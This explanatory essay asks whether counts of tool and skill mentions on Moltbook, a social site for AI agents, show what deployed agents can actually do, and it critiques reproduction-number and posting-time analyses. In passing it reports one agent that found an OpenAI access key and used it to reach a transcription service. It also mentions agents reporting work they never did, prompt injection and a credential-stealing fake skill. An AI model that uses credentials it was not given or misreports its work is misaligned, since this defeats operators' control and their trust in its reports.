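# Text mentions as a measure of what deployed AI agents can do

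## What does it mean to say that a deployed agent can do something?

An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it take actions such as sending a message, changing a file or searching the web. A deployed agent does this for a real user or operator, outside a laboratory test. Since January 2026, many deployed agents have also posted publicly on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, and some of their posts mention the tools, skills and techniques they work with. Researchers have begun to count these text mentions to track how abilities spread among agents. The posts are easy to collect, whereas most records of what agents do are on private machines. How far the counts can replace those records depends on how posting about a tool relates to having it, using it and getting results from it.

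An agent on Moltbook might post, "I now use the calendar skill to book my human's meetings." ("My human" is a common Moltbook expression for the person an agent works for.) For the post to be true, the agent must have the skill and permission to change the calendar. It must have loaded the skill while arranging a meeting, and an entry must have appeared at the right time with the right people invited. "Now use" also implies a habit, so a single booking would hardly be enough. A reader can't check any of this from the post alone.

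### The parts of a deployed agent

An agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and permissions. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as one that lists the free hours in a calendar. When someone asks the agent to set up a meeting with a colleague on Thursday, the harness gives the model the request and a list of available tools. The model writes a call to the calendar tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next call, perhaps to create the event. This repeats until the model writes a final reply. The operator, a person or a company, chooses the model, installs the tools and decides which accounts the agent may access.

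Agents get many of their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard from the AI company Anthropic. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) credit the protocol with spurring marketplaces for skills, such as ClawHub, which held more than 3,000 skills when they wrote *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*.

A skill is a file of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a kind of task. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent skills, separate it from a tool by what it adds. A tool performs one operation and makes no decisions, while a skill covers when to act, in what order, and when to stop. They write a skill as

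S = (C, π, T, R)

where C is the applicability condition, a test of whether the skill suits the present situation and goal. The policy π maps what the agent observes, and what has happened so far, to the next action or to another skill. T is the termination condition, and R is the interface: a name, the inputs the skill needs and what it returns. For the calendar skill, C would hold when the operator asks for a meeting, π would run from checking free hours to sending the invitation, T would end the work once the event exists or no slot fits, and R would take the names and the date. Jiang and colleagues argue that each part is necessary. Without T, for example, a larger workflow that called the skill could not tell when to resume.

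Everyday usage is looser. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a skill for the agent software OpenClaw as a zip file of instructions with optional scripts. All four parts may be just sentences in a document that the model has to interpret each time, so the same calendar skill could work well with one model and badly with another.

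### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is the harness behind most agents on Moltbook. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, under another name, as free and open-source software. It runs on the user's own hardware, where it can manage files directly, and it connects with messaging apps such as Discord and Signal, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes three main components: a Gateway, which manages connections and runs tools; the Skills; and a Heartbeat, a scheduler that works through a checklist of recurring tasks, by default every 30 minutes. Many uses are domestic. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), which announced the August 2026 version, gives the example of an agent that watches an inbox for emails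 from the children's school and sends a message when homework is due. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and a nonprofit foundation now looks after the project. When OpenClaw announced the foundation in July, it said it was growing by 4.5 million new agents a week.

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. Accounts post, comment and vote in topical forums called submolts. The site's rules let only AI agents take part, though people can read it. An OpenClaw agent joins through a skill. The operator sends the agent a link to an instruction file, the agent registers an account as instructed, and the operator confirms ownership with a post on X. The file also adds a visit to Moltbook to the agent's recurring tasks, at intervals of four hours or more in the version Willison copied in the launch week and of 30 minutes in the version Zerhoudi and colleagues quote.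 Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying the site for an undisclosed sum and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr. Moltbook remains open under Meta. In June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents, of which about 207,000 had a verified human owner. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) counted about 185,000 active agents, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

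Outsiders can see an agent's posts but very little of the system that produces them. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a comparison of Moltbook with Reddit, treats each account only as an observed agent because researchers generally do not know its model, prompts, memory system or tools. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), a study of how language differs between submolts, notes that the agents run on various models and have standing instructions that give them different personalities and interests.

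Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as having no persistent memory across sessions, but Chen and colleagues list persistent memory among OpenClaw's features. Each description may be true of some agents. The difference affects how to read the word "now" in the calendar post, because an agent with no record of last week's bookings can draw only on its present input when it writes about its habits.

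### From exposure to repeated success

A post about the calendar skill may stand for any of several events:

| Step | What it means for the calendar skill |
|---|---|
| Exposure | A description of the skill reaches the agent, through a post, a marketplace listing, the operator or the model's training data |
| Mention | The agent publishes text that refers to the skill |
| Acquisition | The skill becomes available to the agent |
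| Invocation | The agent loads the skill, or calls the tool behind it, during a task |
| Successful result | A correct meeting appears in the calendar |
| Repeated success | Meetings keep coming out right over weeks of ordinary requests |

If a capability is the ability to produce a stated kind of result reliably under stated conditions, only repeated success counts as one. Applying this definition takes more detail than posts usually give. A claim of reliability needs a success rate, such as 19 correct bookings in 20. The conditions include the model, the harness, the permissions and the kind of calendar. For example, an agent that works well for one operator may fail for another whose colleagues live in four time zones.

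Some conditions are hard to guess in advance. Willison quotes a post in which an agent says that it knows how PlayStation 2 disc copy protection worked, but that its output goes wrong whenever it tries to write the explanation. It looked to Willison as if the agent had run into Anthropic's content filtering. If so, the model had the knowledge, but the operator could not have got the answer from it.

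A successful result also needs a check that does not depend on the agent's own report. This is difficult even in laboratory tests. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate agents, reports, citing a review of ten benchmarks, that agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. On Moltbook there is usually no check at all.

Real posts tend to report several steps together. In one that Willison quotes, an agent says that its operator installed a skill for controlling an Android phone and connected the device, and that in a first test it opened Google Maps and scrolled through TikTok. Taken at face value, the post covers acquisition, invocation and one success. It also links to a setup guide, which makes the installation more believable, though someone could have written the guide whether or not the test worked. The post doesn't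 establish whether the agent could still operate the phone a week later.

Another post, which Chen and colleagues reproduce, is about a skill that an agent and its operator, a family physician, built to turn a medical newsletter into a podcast. The agent acquired this skill by helping to build it, so it didn't need a marketplace. Jiang and colleagues trace such skills through seven stages: discovery of a recurring task, practice, packaging, storage, retrieval, execution and evaluation. An agent can go through all seven without publishing any text.

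It is probably normal for an agent to have a capability and never post about it. An operator can install a calendar tool, and the agent can book meetings with it for a year without mentioning it in a post. Chen and colleagues describe posting on Moltbook as a discretionary activity alongside an agent's main work as a personal assistant or coding agent. The site reported over 2.8 million registered agents around the time they collected their data in February, yet they found only 32,644 authors who posted in the first eleven days and 6,926 who posted from 10 to 16 February.

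A model whose training data included the manual for a popular calendar service can describe the service in detail, and even recommend it, without access to any calendar. An agent can also sometimes reach a result without a dedicated skill. Willison points to one that made sense of a voice message by converting the audio with FFmpeg, a widely used media program, then finding an OpenAI access key and using it to send the file to a transcription service. The agent apparently improvised with general-purpose programs, so a tally of agents with a transcription skill would not have included it.

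When agents do pass through the steps in order, the share that completes them all is the product of the shares that pass each step, each measured among the agents that passed the step before. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of the agents that post about the calendar skill have it, 60% of those have ever loaded it, and 75% of those have booked a meeting correctly with it. Then 36% of the posting agents (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75) have succeeded at least once, and a smaller share have had a long run of successes. Caban makes a related argument about test scores, multiplying the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the grading, and presents the result as a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem.

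### Mentions as a proxy

A construct is what a measurement is meant to capture. Here the construct may be what an agent has acquired, what it uses or what it can do, and researchers have to choose which. A mention is a proxy, an observable quantity that researchers use in place of a construct that is harder to observe. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a measurement as a measure of its construct. The classic statement of the idea is a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws on that paper in setting standards for trials of AI. Validity in this sense is a property of how a number is interpreted, so a count of posts about calendar skills might be an excellent measure of what agents discuss but a poor measure of what they use.

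The same guidelines warn of two faults that apply to mentions. The first is construct underrepresentation, where a measure covers only part of its construct, as mention counts do when agents use tools without mentioning them. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the construct changes the measure. For example, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily post volume on Moltbook halved after the site redesigned its recurring instructions at the start of March. A raw count of mentions could have fallen too, even if no agent had lost any tools.

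Caban sorts the evidence for construct validity into several kinds. Content validity concerns coverage. A search for mentions of calendar and email skills would not fully measure general tool use if it left out the file and web tools that agents also rely on. Criterion validity concerns agreement with an outside standard. Mentions would have it if the agents that post about the calendar skill also loaded it, either in the same weeks (concurrent validity) or later (predictive validity). There would be convergent evidence if mentions of a skill rose and fell with a related measure, such as its downloads. There would be discriminant evidence if mentions did not correlate with unrelated things, such as an account's tendency to write long posts.

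Criterion evidence is the most direct evidence of whether agents use a skill, but it is also the hardest to get because someone has to inspect the agents. Download counts are easier to get, but they could rise together with mentions just because a skill was in the news.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Given criterion evidence, three figures measure how well mentions identify users. Sensitivity is the share of users who mention the skill. Specificity is the share of non-users who do not mention it. Positive predictive value is the share of mentioners who use it. The table shows 100 invented agents over one month, where "uses" means that the agent loaded the calendar skill at least once and "mentions" means that it posted about the skill at least once.

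| | Mentions the skill | Does not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the skill | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Does not use it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Sensitivity is 20 out of 40, or 50%. Specificity is 54 out of 60, or 90%. Positive predictive value is 20 out of 26, so a reader who took every mention as a sign of use would be right about 77% of the time. Counting mentions would still understate uptake, the share of the population that uses the skill, as 26% instead of 40%.

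Predictive value depends heavily on how common use is. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 agents use the skill, with sensitivity and specificity as before. Five users and nine non-users then mention it, so the predictive value drops to 5 out of 14, or about 36%. Use has fallen by three quarters, but the number of mentioners has fallen by less than half. This makes it hard to track the spread of a new skill through mentions, since new skills start out rare. Even if the number of mentioners equaled the number of users, they could be different agents. For example, if 20 agents used a skill and a different 20 mentioned it, every inference from mention to use would be wrong.

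Each row of the table is an agent, and counting posts instead could give quite different results. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.779 for posts on Moltbook, where 0 means that all accounts post equally and values near 1 mean that a few accounts write nearly everything. A few busy accounts could therefore produce most of the mentions of a skill.

Sensitivity also depends on which 100 agents are chosen. It could conceivably be 50% among accounts that post often, but among all deployed agents it can't exceed the share of users that post. If one user in ten posts, sensitivity is at most 10%, however openly those users write about their tools. OpenClaw's figure of 4.5 million new agents in a week may well include many that people tried once and abandoned, but it is more than twenty times the total number of active agents that De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found on Moltbook.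 This suggests that the upper limit on sensitivity is low for deployed agents as a whole.

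## What do counts of capability mentions on Moltbook show?

*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) is the main attempt so far to track capabilities on Moltbook by counting mentions. The group, based at the University of Passau in Germany, also worked on *Form Without Function*, the longer study of the site. They research information retrieval, which includes search and recommendation systems, and want to know what such systems will learn from users that are agents. In one part of the paper, they examine how fast awareness of capabilities spreads from one submolt to another.

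The group collected 370,737 posts made by 46,872 agents in 4,257 submolts in the site's first 12 days, 28 January to 8 February 2026. These were about 52% of the posts on the site by then. The group searched them for keyword patterns for 47 capabilities, which it sorted by risk into 29 benign (such as GitHub and Python), 11 dual-use (such as trading and automation) and 7 risky (such as injection and exploits). At least one pattern matched posts from 18,350 agents (39%) across 1,818 submolts.

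The authors don't claim that these agents can do what they mention. They call that "a separate question we cannot answer from post data". They treat a mention as a sign of awareness, since an agent that writes about a technique must have come across it somewhere. Of the six steps from exposure to repeated success, the study uses counts of the second step, mention, as evidence about the first. It has no data on the other four.

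### What a keyword match counts

Suppose three agents post these invented sentences: "I wrote a Python script that sorts my human's invoices." "I can't run Python on this machine." "My human is watching Monty Python again." A simple search for "Python" matches all three. The first agent claims to have used the programming language, the second says it can't, and the third is writing about comedy. A narrower pattern could exclude the third, but telling the first two apart requires reading the whole sentence. Zerhoudi and colleagues checked their patterns by manual review but give no error rate, so readers can't easily tell how many of the 18,350 agents would remain after a closer reading.

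Even a sincere claim about Python gives us little information about the agent that makes it. Language models learn to write Python in training, so nearly every agent on the site can do it. The keyword also doesn't distinguish writing code from being able to run it.

The dual-use words are even broader. "Trading" may mean trading shares or trading speed for accuracy, and "automation" could describe almost anything that happens on Moltbook. Among the risky words, the authors separately counted references to prompt injection, a technique for manipulating an agent into ignoring its instructions, and found 1,586 agents that referred to it, in 288 submolts. One agent might be warning others about hidden commands in comments while another is explaining how to write them. Each counts as a mention of a risky capability, though a security team would want to treat the two agents very differently.

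The group counted agents instead of posts, which was sensible because about a third of the posts had the same title and body as another post. But an agent that posts more is still more likely to be counted, because each post is another chance to match a pattern. An agent also counts as never having mentioned a tool if its only mention is in the 48% of posts the group didn't collect.

### How a share of agents becomes a reproduction number

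The study's main result is a set of reproduction numbers. In epidemiology, the basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new cases that one case causes in a population where everyone can still catch the disease. An outbreak can grow if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Zerhoudi and colleagues apply the idea to submolts. A submolt becomes active when an agent in it refers to a capability, and it becomes susceptible again when the discussion stops. Because a submolt can go through this cycle many times, the researchers use the SIS (susceptible, infected, susceptible) model, which epidemiologists use for infections that people can catch repeatedly.

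Let I be the share of submolts that are active, β the rate at which active submolts set off others, and γ the rate at which active ones go quiet. Then

rate of change of I = βI(1 − I) − γI

The first term counts new activations, which need both an active submolt and a susceptible one. The second counts submolts that fall silent. When the two balance, I stops changing and β(1 − I) = γ. In this model R0 = β/γ, so

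R0 = 1/(1 − I)

Baumann and Wichmann (2024), in *Lexical innovations are rarely passed on during one's lifetime*, use the same formula for the spread of new words and explain it intuitively. Each person who has the word makes R0 attempts to pass it on, but only a share 1 − I of those attempts reach someone who doesn't have it yet. If the number of people with the word is steady, each must pass it to exactly one new person, so R0 × (1 − I) = 1. For example, if half the submolts are active at any given time, I is 0.5 and R0 is 2.

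Zerhoudi and colleagues replace I with f, the share of the 18,350 mentioning agents that had referred to a capability by the end of the 12 days. For dual-use capabilities, f is 0.717, which gives 1/(1 − 0.717) = 3.53. They report 2.33 for benign capabilities and 1.26 for risky ones, which correspond to f of about 0.57 and 0.21. For comparison, they cite a range of 1.2 to 1.4 for seasonal influenza.

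I is a share of submolts at one moment, once activity has settled, while f is a share of agents over 12 days when the site was growing fast.

The prompt injection figures show how R0 changes when a model of submolts uses a count of agents. The 1,586 agents that mentioned prompt injection are 8.6% of those that mentioned any capability, which gives the published R0 of 1.09. The 288 submolts where it was mentioned are 15.8% of the 1,818 with any capability mention, which would give 1.19, or 6.8% of all 4,257 submolts, which would give 1.07. None of these percentages is really the right input, since a submolt that discussed injection once on 30 January and never again still counts.

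Counting every agent that has ever mentioned a capability can produce a high R0 even when nothing is spreading. For example, agents might each mention automation in 5% of their posts, at random, without reading anyone else's. After one post each, 5% of them have mentioned it, and the formula gives an R0 of 1.05. After twenty posts each, 64% have mentioned it at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), and R0 is 2.8. It rises only because the agents have written more.

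The assumption of a steady state also fails. The authors report that references doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours. At that pace they would have multiplied millions of times over in 12 days, so the growth must have slowed, but while it lasted the balance that the formula requires did not exist. Much of the growth may have come from Moltbook itself growing. *Form Without Function*, by Zerhoudi and colleagues, reports roughly 200 active agents a day in late January and over 15,000 in early February. If every agent mentioned tools at the same constant rate, that increase alone would have raised daily references about 75-fold.

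Baumann and Wichmann estimated R0 for each word from the share of people who know it, from the age at which people learn it, and from its growth in printed texts. For English words in stable use, the growth estimates agreed weakly with the other two. For English words that were still gaining or losing ground, the relationship reversed. They got the shares of people who know each word mainly from surveys. They argue that texts would have been a poor substitute, because the amount of text a corpus contains from each author probably does not represent what the author knows. Similarly, three posts from an agent may not represent what it can do.

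Zerhoudi and colleagues checked their R0 against the growth in references. This check also requires knowing how long a case takes to produce the next one. In the simple version that Baumann and Wichmann use, R0 = 1 + rL, where r is the growth rate and L is how long a case can pass something on. A doubling time of 12 hours makes r about 0.058 per hour. L then has to be about 4.5 hours to give the risky figure of 1.26, and about 44 hours to give the dual-use figure of 3.53. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that their two methods agree at intervals of 5 to 39 hours, which they call realistic. But unless the interval is measured separately, almost any R0 can fit the growth curve. It is also unclear why a mention of trading should take nearly ten times as long to produce the next mention as a mention of exploits does.

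### Other ways to calculate R0 from the same counts

The size of R0 also depends on which agents are in the denominator. The paper divides by the 18,350 agents that mentioned at least one capability and calls them the exposed population. In epidemiology, the exposed population also includes people who could have fallen ill but didn't. The other 28,522 agents could read the same posts and had as much chance to take up a reference. The paper reports that using all 46,872 agents lowers R0 to between 1.09 and 1.39.

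The formula itself is another choice. The authors call 1/(1 − f) the attack-rate formula, but that name usually belongs to a different equation, for epidemics that pass through a population once and leave people immune. If everyone is susceptible at the start, it is

R0 = −ln(1 − f)/f

where f is the share that has caught the disease by the end. A cumulative share is the right input here, which makes the equation a closer match to what the group counted. For dual-use capabilities it gives 1.76. The table applies both formulas to both denominators, with f for the benign and risky categories worked out from the published R0.

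| Calculation | Dual-use | Benign | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 − f), mentioning agents (published) | 3.53 | 2.33 | 1.26 |
| 1/(1 − f), all agents | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| −ln(1 − f)/f, mentioning agents | 1.76 | 1.48 | 1.12 |
| −ln(1 − f)/f, all agents | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

The lower figures aren't better estimates. *The R0 package*, which describes software for estimating reproduction numbers, says the one-pass equation assumes that everyone mixes evenly, nobody joins or leaves, and nobody intervenes. Moltbook met none of these assumptions. Still, the dual-use figure can be three times that of influenza or slightly below it, depending on choices that the data don't determine.

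Every figure in the table is above 1 because R0 is calculated as 1/(1 − f), which is greater than 1 whenever f is above zero. The authors acknowledge that any mention produces an R0 above 1 "by construction" and say that the differences between categories are what matter. Yet they treat R0 staying above 1 in both halves of the 12 days as confirmation, although it had to if agents mentioned each category in both halves. They interpret the 1.09 for prompt injection to mean that new submolts take up the subject faster than old ones drop it. But 1.09 only restates the count of 1,586 agents, and it would be the same if all of them had posted on one afternoon and then stopped.

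R0 rises with f, so ranking the categories by R0 is the same as ranking them by the share of agents that mention them. This share depends on how many keywords a category has and how broad they are. For example, injection alone gives an R0 of 1.09, while the seven risky capabilities together give 1.26. Adding an eighth could raise the figure but not lower it. The paper attributes the higher R0 of dual-use capabilities to their broader applicability, but keywords as common as "trading" and "automation" could also produce it.

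The formula also magnifies keyword-matching errors. Suppose a fifth of the agents in the dual-use count matched only by accident, through phrases like "trading speed for accuracy". With the denominator unchanged, f would drop from 0.717 to 0.574 and R0 from 3.53 to 2.35, almost exactly the benign figure.

### Would suppression work?

The authors' most striking conclusion is that references to capabilities resist suppression. Nobody tried to suppress anything in this part of the study. The authors took their values of R0 and calculated what would happen if something, such as moderation, made transmission less likely. They state the rule they use, which is that R0 falls in proportion to transmission:

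new R0 = old R0 × (1 − X)

where X is the size of the cut. This is correct for the SIS model, because R0 = β/γ and the cut applies to β. A 30% cut should therefore reduce the dual-use figure from 3.53 to 3.53 × 0.7 = 2.47. The paper gives 2.01.

Applying the 30% cut to f instead of R0 does produce 2.01. The cut lowers f from 0.717 to 0.502, and the first formula then gives 1/(1 − 0.502) = 2.01. The same method reproduces the published figures for the most extreme scenario, a 70% cut combined with faster recovery, if each f is multiplied by 0.15. Those figures are 1.12 for dual-use, 1.09 for benign and 1.03 for risky capabilities. A 70% cut followed by a halving leaves 0.15 of the original f, and the halving would fit a doubled recovery rate.

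| Scenario | Dual-use | Benign | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut (published) | 3.53 | 2.33 | 1.26 |
| 30% cut, applied to R0 | 2.47 | 1.63 | 0.88 |
| 30% cut, applied to f | 2.01 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| 70% cut, applied to R0 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| f × 0.15 (matches the published extreme scenario) | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.03 |

Under the stated rule, a 70% cut alone brings benign and risky capabilities below 1, and faster recovery could only lower the figures further. If the recovery rate doubled, dual-use capabilities would end at 0.53. All three published figures are higher than the rule allows, however recovery was modeled.

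The formula gives an R0 above 1 however small f is, so a calculation that reduces f can never show suppression succeeding. Even removing 99% of the mentions would leave R0 above 1, though no higher than 1.01. The finding that no intervention brings any category below 1 therefore comes from the formula and would hold for any data.

Under the stated rule, a cut of 1 − 1/R0 brings R0 down to 1. Since R0 = 1/(1 − f), that cut equals f. Dual-use references would need a cut of about 72%, benign ones 57% and risky ones 21%. If the published R0 were sound, risky references would be the easiest to stop, which is close to the opposite of what a reader would take from the paper. But these thresholds have every problem of the R0 values used to calculate them, so they aren't a reason for confidence in moderation.

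Moltbook's changes to its rules are better evidence, since they really happened. *Form Without Function*, by Zerhoudi and colleagues, describes several. On 14 February the site told agents not to post cryptocurrency promotion in its largest submolt, and such posts there fell 83%, from 24,055 a day to 4,167. Total posting also fell, so their share of the submolt only dropped from 40.5% to 35.7%, and it rose to 53% after another rule change on 25 February. Rules can evidently reduce one kind of post quickly, but the reduction doesn't always last.

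### What the timing of mentions shows

The study has one test that doesn't depend on R0. If agents pick up mentions of a capability from each other, those mentions should cluster in time, because one sets off the next. The study randomly shuffled the mentions' timestamps 1,000 times, keeping fixed which agent had posted in which submolt, and compared the timing patterns in the real and shuffled data.

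For benign capabilities, the real data lay 2.44 standard deviations from the average of the shuffled versions (z = 2.44, p = 0.005). For dual-use capabilities, z was 9.07 (p < 0.001). The paper concludes that chance is unlikely to explain either pattern but could explain the timing for risky capabilities (p = 0.993).

Shuffling is an established test for social influence. *Detecting Social Influence in Event Cascades by Comparing Discriminative Rankers* (2018) explains that a random order breaks any effect of one person on another, so any clustering that remains must have another cause. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019), which classifies ways of shuffling records of contacts, notes that this kind of shuffling preserves the overall set of event times. If all of Moltbook was busy on 4 February, it is just as busy on that day in every shuffled version, so a surge that affects all agents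 alike can't produce a high z.

Surges in activity that affect only some agents can make mentions look clustered. Suppose an agent joins on 2 February, writes six posts about trading in ten minutes and never returns. The shuffled versions scatter its six mentions over 12 days, mostly at times when the agent wasn't there. The real data then look clustered, even though no other agent was involved. This kind of behavior was common on Moltbook. *Form Without Function*, by Zerhoudi and colleagues, reports that the hundred most active agents still present at the end of the 40 days worked in bursts, with 26% of the gaps between their actions shorter than a second. It also reports that agents arrived in waves and soon fell silent, with the largest group of dropouts last active around 1 and 2 February.

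*Influence Analysis in the Blogosphere* (2012), which used a related test on blogs, states that shuffling assumes other reasons for people to resemble each other stay roughly constant over the period studied. That period was 12 hours in the blog study, but the Moltbook test covers 12 days. In that time the site had a security breach on 31 January and restarted on 3 February, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). On 5 February it changed its instructions so that agents checked in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. Agents' reasons for posting probably did not stay constant through these events.

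The test gives some evidence that benign and dual-use mentions are not scattered independently in time. It can't distinguish agents that learn from each other from agents that post in bursts, arrive together or react to the same news. The authors say that similar prompts could also lead agents to write similar posts without any contact. A version that moved references only within the hours when each agent was active would be more convincing. The z-score also doesn't measure how strongly capabilities spread. With tens of thousands of references, even a small departure from chance can produce a large z, so 9.07 against 2.44 doesn't mean that dual-use capabilities spread almost four times as well.

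The result for risky capabilities (p = 0.993) is odder than the paper suggests. In a test of this kind, p is normally the share of shuffled versions that show at least as much clustering as the real data. If the paper uses that definition, the real mentions were less clustered than those in about 99% of the shuffled versions. This is nearly as unusual as the benign result, but in the other direction. A steady trickle of security warnings could produce this pattern, but so could several other things. The test found no sign of spread for risky capabilities, the category where spread would matter most.

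### Does exposure set an upper limit?

The authors argue that their counts would be useful even if mentions are no evidence of ability. An agent can't adopt a capability it has never encountered, they argue, so the rate of exposure sets an upper limit on how fast capabilities can spread. This would appeal to anyone worried about a dangerous skill, because outsiders can't inspect the agents' machines but could use public posts to put a ceiling on the number of agents that might have the skill.

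The strongest form of the argument, which is hard to fault, counts every possible route to a skill as exposure: a post, a marketplace listing, an operator's instruction, the model's training data, or the agent's own work if it wrote the skill itself. Every agent that has adopted the skill has then also been exposed to it, so adopters can't outnumber exposed agents at any given time. This requires no assumption about honesty or competence.

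The trouble starts when a count of mentions takes the place of exposure. For the ceiling to hold, there must be at least as many agents that mention the skill as agents that have it, and nothing guarantees this. An invented case with 1,000 agents on the site shows how far apart the numbers can be:

| Group | Agents |
|---|---|
| Have the skill because their operators installed it, and never mention it | 300 |
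| Read about it on Moltbook, install it and never mention it | 40 |
| Read about it, install it and mention it | 10 |
| Read about it and mention it, but don't install it | 40 |
| Read about it and do nothing | 110 |
| Never encounter it | 500 |

Only 50 agents mention the skill, but 350 have it, so the supposed upper limit is one seventh of the true number. Even a perfect record of who read about the skill on Moltbook would give a count of 200, which is still too low because some operators found the skill elsewhere.

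A skill can reach many agents at once when operators install it. If a new version of a harness included a skill, every agent whose operator installed the update would have it the same day, without any posts. The skill for using Moltbook is a real example, since every OpenClaw agent that joined through it had the skill before writing anything on the site.

Silent readers are probably common as well. In the group's 12 days of data, 39% of the agents had written at most one post. Some may have been abandoned accounts, but others could have been reading the site several times a day and adopting whatever looked useful. Some agents may also write only comments. More agents commented than posted throughout the 40-day study.

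The ceiling isn't useful for Python and GitHub. Models learned about both in training, so nearly every agent had encountered them before Moltbook opened, and a rise in mentions after 28 January can't be a rise in awareness. The argument is stronger for new skills, which are also what people who track the spread of abilities most want to know about.

The paper discusses how fast capabilities can spread, but its argument limits only the total number of adopters, not how fast they adopt. Suppose that 500 agents read about a skill in January, when it doesn't work. Its author fixes it on 1 March, and 200 of those agents install it that day, while only ten others read about it for the first time. The total number of adopters, 200, is still below the 510 agents exposed. But adoption that day is twenty times as fast as new exposure, so the rate of new exposure doesn't limit the rate of adoption.

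A limited version of the argument could work for a skill that first appears in a Moltbook post and is available only there. The number of agents that opened the post would then be an upper limit on the number that got the skill from it. Moltbook's servers may record how many agents opened the post, but the number that later wrote about the skill could be far smaller.

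## Why might an agent mention a tool it does not use?

Some mentions are clearly not reports of use. For example, one of the most discussed posts from Moltbook's first days, which Chen and colleagues reproduce in part, warned about a fake weather skill that stole login details. Other mentions look exactly like honest reports, but an operator may have dictated them, a script may have filled in a template, or someone may be selling the tool. Agents also sometimes report work they never did, even when nobody steers them.

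### Operators who dictate or steer posts

An operator can shape an agent's posts by writing the standing instructions that set its personality and interests, telling it to post about a subject, or supplying the exact words. Strangers could also interfere until Moltbook reset every agent's login in early February 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion*, by Ning Li of Tsinghua University, cites a report by the news site 404 Media that an exposed database let people post as any agent.

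Moltbook's instruction file suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today" or ask for advice on a tricky problem. Ning Li found wording that matched the file's suggestions in 5,585 of 226,938 posts, about 2.5%. These posts earned 38 upvotes on average, while the others earned 8. An agent that did no work that day receives the same suggestion and may write a story about helping anyway.

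A post dictated by an operator could be more reliable than one the agent wrote alone, because the operator knows which skills the agent has. But dictated posts reflect what operators want to publicize, and in a count of mentions, one enthusiastic operator with many agents can look like a trend.

### Posting times as a sign of human direction

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li tried to separate accounts that run by themselves from accounts that people direct. OpenClaw agents visited Moltbook on a schedule, at first every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. A person who prompts an agent at odd moments breaks the rhythm. Ning Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

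CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2. Gaps of half an hour, 13 hours, half an hour and 2 hours have the same average but a CoV well above 1. Ning Li treated accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The remaining 82% of all accounts had fewer than five posts, which was too few to classify.

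The main support for the method comes from an outage after the security breach. The paper reports that Moltbook was offline for 44 hours, but the start and end times it gives are 68 hours apart. Operators then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Ning Li infers that the agents under close human direction came back first, but elsewhere writes the opposite, that agents on a schedule resumed before their operators re-engaged.

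The outage could have produced the 87.7% by itself. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the outage and ten times after it, would have 18 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44. Its CoV would be about 1.5, so it would count as human-influenced. Ning Li describes removing only gaps shorter than a second. Accounts that returned quickly had probably posted before the outage, so they were especially likely to have one very long gap.

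An agent may also visit the site every four hours without posting each time. If it posts on each visit with probability p, independently of earlier visits, the CoV of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on one visit in four has a CoV of 0.87. Only agents that post on more than three quarters of their visits would fall below 0.5, so the method could miss most of the agents that run by themselves.

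The results also changed a lot between versions. In the version of *The Moltbook Illusion* dated 7 February, 26.5% of accounts were autonomous and 36.8% human-influenced. Five days later, after Ning Li had added four days of data and raised the minimum from three posts to five, the shares were 15.3% and 54.8%. In the first version, irregular accounts more often had owners with no followers on X, and their posts contained more promotional language, but in the second, neither ownership nor content was significantly associated with timing. The 36.9% in the outage comparison is close to the older estimate, and the accounts that returned early stand out less when compared with 54.8%. Ning Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin to test the method on.

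*Form Without Function*, by Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast interprets irregular bursts of activity as a sign of automation. Of the hundred busy accounts that the researchers saw working in bursts, 99 had a CoV above 0.7. One had produced 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person types. An irregular account may therefore have a person behind it, a script, or an agent that posts only now and then, so the 54.8% is not a reliable estimate of how many accounts people direct.

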